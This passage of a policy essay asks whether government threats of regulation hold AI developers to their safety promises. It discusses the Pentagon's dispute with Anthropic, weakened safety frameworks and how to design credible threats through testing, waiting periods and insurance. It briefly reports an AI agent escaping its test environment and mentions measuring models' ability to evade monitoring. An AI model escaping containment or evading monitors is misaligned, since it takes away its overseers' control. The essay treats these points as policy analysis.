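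Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon carried out the threat. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic. The Center thinks OpenAI took note of what had happened to its rival.

Courts have since split over two versions of the designation, made under different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other 2–1. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), and the ruling still stood in mid-November. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to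 influence its models was a security risk. A developer needs some of that ability to enforce any safety limit after delivery, so the ruling may make such limits harder to offer to military customers.

This is the clearest threat in the AI record. It met all three conditions for counting a threat and passed nearly all six tests, so the tests would have predicted at least a partial concession. Anthropic may have expected to win in court, or thought that yielding would damage its relations with staff and other customers by more than the contract was worth. Its leaders may also simply have believed these uses were wrong.

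### Did safety frameworks follow the pressure?

If threats of regulation shape companies' safety frameworks, companies should tighten them when pressure rises and loosen them when it falls. The timing of the first frameworks roughly fits this prediction. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, two months after the White House commitments, and OpenAI published one that December. Google DeepMind did so in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit.

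Federal pressure fell in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. In April, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework allowing it to relax some safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It cited competition and the lack of progress on federal safety rules.

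Neither change shows that falling pressure was the main cause. Both companies were also responding to competition, which they would have faced under any president. OpenAI's clause makes the free-rider problem part of its policy. Anthropic kept its restrictions on military use under direct threat in the same week that it rewrote and weakened its framework.

California's SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic made its change. The law requires a company to follow its framework but lets the company decide how strict that framework is, so a company worried about breaking a demanding promise has a reason to make a weaker one. When pressure rose again in June 2026, Anthropic introduced a better classifier and gave the government more access, but did not restore the promise it had dropped.

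### Coding the episodes

| Episode | Qualifies as a threat? | Outcome | Evidence of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | No, the order was coming anyway | Symbolic change, if counted | Another cause as plausible |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No penalty | Excluded | None needed |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | No, a standing power | Substantive change, if counted | Documented, but an existing law |
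| California's bills, 2024–25 | No offer to withdraw them | Threat carried out, if counted | None needed |
| Pentagon demand, 2026 | Yes | Threat carried out | None needed |
| Export controls, June 2026 | Not under a strict definition | Substantive change, if counted | Documented |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | No stated consequence | Temporary substantive change, if counted | Request documented, threat inferred |
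| Federal testing framework, 2026 | No stated consequence | Pending | Text still secret |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | No stated consequence | Pending, symbolic so far | Another cause as plausible |

Only one episode clearly qualifies, and in that case officials wanted fewer limits. One case is too few to calculate a success rate. The six tests still help compare the episodes in which a government had some way to act.

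| Test | White House, 2023 | EU code | California's bills | Export controls | GPT-5.6 | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | President for an order, Congress for a law | Commission | Legislature and governor | Commerce alone, but disputed | Same power, unused | Pentagon alone, but disputed |
| Fallback | None drafted | Common rules, not drafted | Full bill | Keep the models offline | Block the release | Other suppliers |
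| Date | None | 2 August 2025 | End of each session | Immediate | Launch day | 27 February |
| Cost of acting | Moderate | High, needs expertise | Low | Low for officials, high for users | Similar | Loss of Anthropic's models |
| Could the company comply? | Yes, on vague terms | Yes, by signing | Yes | Yes, once it knew the problem | Yes | Yes |
| Unity | Congress divided | Broad | Governor opposed the first bill | Administration acted together | Mixed public statements | Administration united, courts divided |

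The two quickest changes, at Anthropic and OpenAI in June, came when the executive branch could stop a release without waiting for Congress. Neither company had to share the burden with its rivals or wait for a committee to agree. But officials understood enough to demand only a fix for one technique and a short delay. Nobody has used this power to make a developer keep a broad safety promise.

### Other reasons to make or keep a promise

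Reputation could explain much of this behaviour without any threat. In Wang and colleagues' study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum were the six highest scorers, each with at least 60%. They sell to businesses that care about security, and journalists watch them closely. They also have more staff to write the documents that earned points. Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public shortly before its settlement with the government, and Bove notes that an open quarrel could have hindered the sale.

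Liability is a growing concern for AI developers. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company that might have to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent one, even if legislators ignore the issue. But liability can also discourage companies from making clear promises, because claimants can quote them in court. This may have happened with Do Not Track.

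Some developers also want regulation. In its statement on the export controls, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, but objected that this order did not follow one. 高 reports that Google proposed an industry-backed body, under federal supervision, to verify voluntary audits. A company may sincerely believe in the danger and still support rules partly because it expects them to burden its competitors more. Whatever its motives, a company that wants a well-designed law has little reason to concede anything when threatened with one. So far, these companies have changed their behavior most quickly in response to a different kind of pressure, an unpredictable order that takes a product away.

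## How to design a threat that would hold AI developers to their promises

The American government forced two models off the market in June 2026, which led Anthropic to add a new safeguard within 18 days. An order like that can fix one flaw, but to hold a developer to a promise for years, officials need to decide beforehand what they will do if the company breaks it. They have to choose which promise to secure, what fallback to draft, what triggers it, who checks compliance, and what ends the threat.

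### Which promise to secure

The Seoul commitments included a promise to publish a safety framework, which is easy to keep, and a promise to stop if the risk grew too high, which outsiders can hardly check. Promises about procedure are harder to keep than the first and easier to check than the second. For example, a company might promise to let outsiders test each model before release, or to wait a set time before using a new model to help build the next one.

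*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three conditions for a limit on the computing power that companies use to make their models more capable. The limit has to slow progress substantially, hold up when companies relabel their work to escape it, and be simple enough that experts would mostly agree on what it covers. Westover and Sheffield would rather catch some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. The second and third conditions are useful for judging any promise.

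A waiting period is fairly well suited to a regulatory threat. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters reporting cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The gap between what Anthropic will do alone and what Amodei thinks every company should do gives a rough idea of what a threat would have to add.

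Testing before release is probably the best place to start. Everyone can see when a release happens, and a company can arrange the tests without its rivals' agreement. But testing misses harm a model does inside the company before release, so a government worried about that would want the waiting period as well.

### What to draft in advance

Officials could threaten fines, a licensing system, a requirement to pay for outside tests, or a ban on releasing untested models. Fines are simple to write into law, but those in recent state laws are tiny compared with these companies' value. A licensing agency could refuse to approve a dangerous model, but the government would first have to hire people who understand such models. Requiring developers to hire approved testers would take far fewer officials.

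A good fallback would combine that duty with the ban, so that a model could not go on sale without a test report. A company that put off the tests would then delay its own revenue.

Developers may offer to write the text themselves, and their knowledge can improve it, as NERC's did for the electricity law. In autumn 2026 a draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than a competing proposal, and not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. The following month Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a floor and leave states free to go further, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted these passages with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. An official who starts from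 a company's draft should first check which existing laws it would cancel.

### A date or an event

A date is hard to dispute, and officials can set it to suit the political calendar. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. That probably makes a federal bill more likely to pass, although President Trump could veto it. A deadline in early 2028 would give companies a year to comply and leave the same Congress most of a year to act, while a deadline in December 2028 would leave it almost no time.

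A trigger based on what models can do would work earlier than one based on an accident, provided people can agree on how to measure those capabilities. Accidents produce votes for regulation, as the 2003 blackout did, but only after people have been harmed.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's own scores, even though they help its competitors. Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor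 what models do.

Altman and Brockman argued that without shared rules, cautious developers fall behind. They said OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its test environment, and that the pause had hurt it competitively. They had offered a possible trigger, but as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

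In a reply on 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's scores and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three problems with using perplexity as a limit. The first is that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems, which can make it much more capable without changing its perplexity. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives Kaplan's example of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had the better perplexity, so a limit would have stopped it before o3, even though o3 scored higher on a combined measure of ability (149 against 137).

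Companies could also adjust their training to make the perplexity score look worse without making the model less capable. A company held back in the first stage would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from people's intentions. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic is also concerned that companies might use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

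These are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but other single measures have problems too. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thought perplexity much better than counting computing power, because companies keep learning to do more with the same amount. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A legislature could make outside testing compulsory once a model crossed a limit on any of these four measures. Companies would then gain little by gaming one measure, but officials would have to settle more disputes about whether a model had crossed a limit. A fixed date on which the law took effect regardless would keep those disputes from delaying it indefinitely.

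### Who checks

A company knows its own models best and has the most to gain from a favourable result. The White House commitment in September provided for independent audits, but Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Outside evaluators can learn a lot when a company gives them access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal evidence to estimate how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the removed material. Readers therefore knew that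 evidence was missing but had to trust METR's judgement.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the law to require evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. Such evaluators would notice things a visitor would miss, though they might grow too friendly with the people they assess. Government testers could demand access and keep trade secrets confidential, but an administration could use the same access to punish a company it disliked.

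A reasonable compromise is for outside evaluators to do the tests and send their full reports to a public authority. All developers should pay for this through a compulsory fee, as listed American companies do for FASB. A developer then could not punish a strict evaluator by hiring a different one.

### What ends the threat

Officials lose their leverage if they drop the threat when companies sign a promise, before any company has kept it, as happened with the paper and PVC industries. But companies have no reason to comply if officials will never drop the threat.

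Officials could instead postpone the law by a year for each year of verified testing, and drop the threat after, say, five such years. A serious breach would bring back the original date. Officials would have to define a serious breach in advance, or every late report would reopen the dispute over what counts as one. When the threat expired, they would also have to reconsider the promise itself, since tests designed for today's models may be of little use by then.

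### A worked example: testing before release

All the numbers in this example are invented. A government wants three developers of equal size to let outsiders test every major model for 30 days before release. The delay and extra staff would cost each company $40 million a year. If the companies refuse, the minister will introduce a licensing law that would cost each of them $200 million a year.

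At first the companies think the law has a 30% chance of passing. Refusing would cost each of them $60 million a year on average, so all three should accept if doing so removes the risk. That holds whenever the chance is above 20%, so they should refuse if an election cut the chance to 15%.

Suppose there is no election, but a public auditor estimates that licensing would cost the government $600 million a year, while the minister's officials value the testing at only $500 million. The companies decide she is bluffing and put the chance that she will carry out her threat at 5%. She then replaces her bill with a narrower one that makes developers pay approved private testers and bars them from releasing untested models. It would cost the government $100 million a year and each company another $100 million. Because she would now gain by carrying out the threat, the companies put the chance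 that she will do so at 60%.

| Situation | Chance of the law | Cost of the law to each company | Average cost of refusing | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing law, first estimate | 30% | $200m | $60m | Accept |
| After an unfavourable election | 15% | $200m | $30m | Refuse |
| Once the government's costs are known | 5% | $200m | $10m | Refuse |
| Narrower law | 60% | $100m | $60m | Accept |

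The narrower law is half as burdensome as licensing but puts as much pressure on the companies as licensing did at first. A minister who threatens a harsher law may weaken her threat if that law would also be worse for her.

Suppose one company will refuse whatever happens. If the minister has said the narrower law will cover everyone unless all three sign, the other two cannot prevent that law from applying. Signing would cost them $40 million each without reducing the risk, so they should refuse too. The EU's code of practice had a similar weakness.

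The minister would do better to exempt companies that have already accepted testing. The other two companies could then each avoid an average loss of $60 million by signing, whatever the holdout did. But the holdout would release its models a month earlier and might take some of their customers. If each lost $10 million a year this way, signing would cost $50 million and still be worthwhile. If each lost $30 million a year, signing would cost $70 million, and they would refuse unless they thought the law had more than a 70% chance of passing. She therefore has to act quickly against a holdout, before the companies that signed lose enough business to regret it.

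### Insurance and enforcement by rivals

Two proposals would give other companies a reason to put pressure on the holdout. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes requiring developers to insure themselves against catastrophes. A company that could never pay for the worst accident it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. An insurer that would have to pay can inspect the company, charge more for risky behaviour or refuse cover. But insurance can also make a company careless, since someone else will pay, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's supervision outweighs that effect.

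Trout therefore prefers a narrow insurance requirement, covering only catastrophic risks at a few large developers, to a broad one that any insurer could meet. A specialised insurer would provide the cover, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. The law would bar a company from using an insurer it had set up just to cover itself. American nuclear power already works similarly. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, utilities founded an institute that inspects and rates their plants. Their mutual insurer takes the institute's ratings into account, and a federal regulator can still shut a plant down.

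If the law required AI developers to carry insurance, a mutual insurer could stop a company from operating by withdrawing its cover, a power the Frontier Model Forum lacks. Members would also share the bill for each other's disasters, so they would want to know what the others were doing. Pricing is the weak point, because with few policyholders and no record of AI catastrophes, an insurer would have to guess, and a mutual might guess low to please its owners. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks. The company did not fund the research but could benefit from such a law.

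*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines promises enforced by either rivals or an outside institution. In its model, two developers race for a prize. Precautions cost money and slow a developer down, but a developer that skips them may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, both would do better by taking them once the risk of disaster exceeds about 33%, but competition leads them to skip precautions until the risk reaches about 78%.

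Punishing all risk-taking would help when the risk is between those two figures, but it would also discourage risks worth taking below 33%, and a regulator may not know how high the risk is. So Han and colleagues let developers choose whether to promise. The promise binds only if both developers make it, and only a developer that breaks it is penalised, by being slowed down. This produces more caution between the two figures than punishment alone, and developers that never promised can still take risks below 33% without penalty.

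In the model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If it also hurt the public, precautions would be worthwhile at a much lower risk than 33%. The careful developers in the model stop being careful when their rival refuses to promise, much as OpenAI's framework allows it to relax some safeguards if a rival does. A government would need a fallback for companies that never promise anything, and the exemption in the worked example would give them a reason to join.

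### The case against governing by threat

Halfteck explained what makes a legislative threat credible but concluded that legislators should not use one. *Legislative Threats* argues that a threat lets a legislator change policy without a majority. Colleagues never vote on it, the president has nothing to veto and the courts have no statute to review. Halfteck accepts that threats may be efficient at first but thinks the damage to democracy, stability and investment always outweighs the gains in the long run. "Always" is too strong, because nobody can measure that damage precisely enough to compare it with the benefits. But the objection that nobody votes on a threat applies directly to AI. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the request of two White House offices, though there was no vote or published order.

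Álvarez Ugarte is more concerned with secrecy, since officials can apply informal pressure where neither the public nor other affected groups can object. *Ruling by bullying* also sets out the best defence of threats, from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argues that when regulators know little about a fast-moving industry, a threat is better than a badly designed rule or no action. AI fits that description well, but officials who know little are also more likely to demand the wrong thing, and without a consultation they might not hear that it is wrong.

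Officials can also use threats to control speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group accused a New York financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of pressing insurers and banks to cut ties with it because of its views. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the group had plausibly alleged a First Amendment violation. Officials may criticise opinions and try to persuade others, but they may not coerce companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf.

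Álvarez Ugarte doubts that courts can police this line, because judges need to see private communications to recognise a threat, and companies rarely sue. In 2025 ABC took Jimmy Kimmel's show off the air after the head of the Federal Communications Commission publicly pressed the network. A demand to change how a chatbot describes a politician would be much closer to that case than a demand to test whether a model can break into computers, and officials who can block a release could make both. The fallback should therefore list the dangers that testers may examine and leave out political opinions.

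The leading companies may also shape the promise to suit themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic did delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But even a sincere company can propose rules that it can afford more easily than a start-up can. Officials can reduce this advantage by applying the duty only to the most capable models and giving smaller developers a say in the tests.

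### Publishing the threat, or passing the law first

Álvarez Ugarte proposes making routine contacts between officials and companies more transparent. For AI, a government could publish each demand, its deadline and the consequence of refusing. Some details, such as the classified tests of hacking ability, would have to stay secret. Officials could follow METR's practice and say what kind of information they had left out and whether their decision depended on it. Publishing the demands would also help the threat work, because companies could see that their rivals faced the same demand.

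But disclosure does not give legislators a vote. Halfteck's alternative is a law that targets particular outcomes or risks, takes effect later and expires under set conditions. For AI, a legislature could pass the testing duty now but suspend it while companies kept their promise. Legislators would have voted on it, courts could review it, and companies would no longer have to guess whether it would pass. But the legislature would have to agree on the trigger and the tests before knowing which dangers will matter most. It would also need a majority at the start, which a threat does not. Still, if legislators lack the votes for a suspended law, developers have good reason to doubt that the legislature could pass one after a promise fails.
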